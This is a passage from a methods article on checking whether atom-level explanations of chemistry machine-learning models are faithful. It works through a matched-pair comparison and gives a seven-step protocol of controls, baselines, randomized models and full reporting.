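ΔA = Σ aᵢ (molecule 1) − Σ aᵢ (molecule 2)

They then compare ΔA with ΔF, the difference between the model's two predictions. If both molecules are real compounds, this avoids the unrealistic inputs that masking creates. Comparing ΔF with the measured difference in the property, or with a suitable quantum-chemical calculation, also tests the model.

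In an invented example, the molecules differ at one position, which holds either a hydroxyl group or a hydrogen, and the hydroxyl group raises the measured log solubility by 1.8. Each row shows a different combination of model and explanation.

| ΔA | ΔF | Measured difference | Explanation | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Faithful | Right |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Unfaithful | Right |
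| 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | Faithful | Wrong |
| 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | Unfaithful | Wrong |

The last row is the hard case from the chlorine example, and here it is easy to spot. One pair isn't enough, because a model can get a single difference right by luck. Janssen and colleagues compute the correlation between ΔA and ΔF over many pairs and count how often the signs agree. They also check how much the attributions change in the part the two molecules share. If the property is a sum over atoms, these attributions should hardly change. For other properties, a change in the shared part may be real, so ΔA and ΔF can differ even if the explanation is faithful.

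The test is easier for some explanation methods than others. Janssen and colleagues' own method replaces each atom with several other elements and averages the changes in the prediction, so it already resembles the test. A good result would be more impressive for a gradient-based method.

Some controls test a model without using an explanation of its predictions. Lamens and Bajorath describe a model that proposes compounds for a given protein sequence. It tolerated random changes to the sequence as long as about 50–60% of the original remained, whichever parts those were. The model reproduced known active compounds, but it had evidently not learned which parts of a protein bind a compound.

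### A protocol

Chuang and Keiser, in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning needs purposeful control experiments, just as laboratory science does. For a comparison between an explanation and a physical reference, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Fix the comparison in advance. Before computing any attributions, write down the physical reference, the partition, the mapping to atoms, the expected sign, the statistic and the rule for choosing molecules. Try out the procedure on a few molecules and leave them out of the final test. This rules out a match that comes from trying many comparisons and keeping the best.

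2. Compare atoms within each molecule, and separately among atoms of the same element. The comparison within molecules rules out a match that only reflects differences between polar and non-polar molecules. The comparison within elements rules out scores that merely distinguish oxygen and nitrogen from carbon. Where the data allow, compare copies of the same functional group too.

3. Compare the attributions with simple baselines. These could include the element, the fixed Crippen contributions for logP and the distance to the nearest oxygen or nitrogen. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that trivial methods, such as picking random atoms or bonds, can recover the known answers in some benchmarks. If the attributions don't match the reference better than the baselines do, the match is no evidence that they contain anything more.

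4. Repeat the analysis on randomized models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests networks with the same architecture and random weights, or networks trained on shuffled labels. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. If the trained model matches the reference clearly better than all of them, the match can't come only from the architecture, the input features or the attribution formula. It is also worth training the real model several times, since *Interpretation of QSAR Models by Coloring Atoms* (2019) raises the question of how robust atom colours are.

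5. Test the model on data from new sources. Blevins and Quigley recommend test sets from authors who don't appear in the training data, and Jablonka also suggests splitting the data by date. Good results on such data make it less likely that the model's accuracy depends on recognising who made a molecule. They don't rule out shortcuts that all the sources share.

6. Change the molecules. Use matched pairs to compare the change in attribution with the change in prediction, and the change in prediction with a measurement or a new DFT calculation. Include groups with low scores as well as high ones, because a shortcut may be in a part that the explanation didn't highlight. This step can rule out an unfaithful explanation of the changes tested, and it is the only one that directly separates errors in the explanation from errors in the model.

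7. Report every result, including failures. State how many molecules and references the study tried, and show poor matches as well as good ones. If several explanations fit the model's behaviour equally well, report them all. This prevents readers from mistaking a few good examples for a general result. Failures can be informative in their own right: Jablonka's guesses about authors, journals and dates were no help in predicting battery capacity, which showed that this kind of shortcut isn't inevitable.
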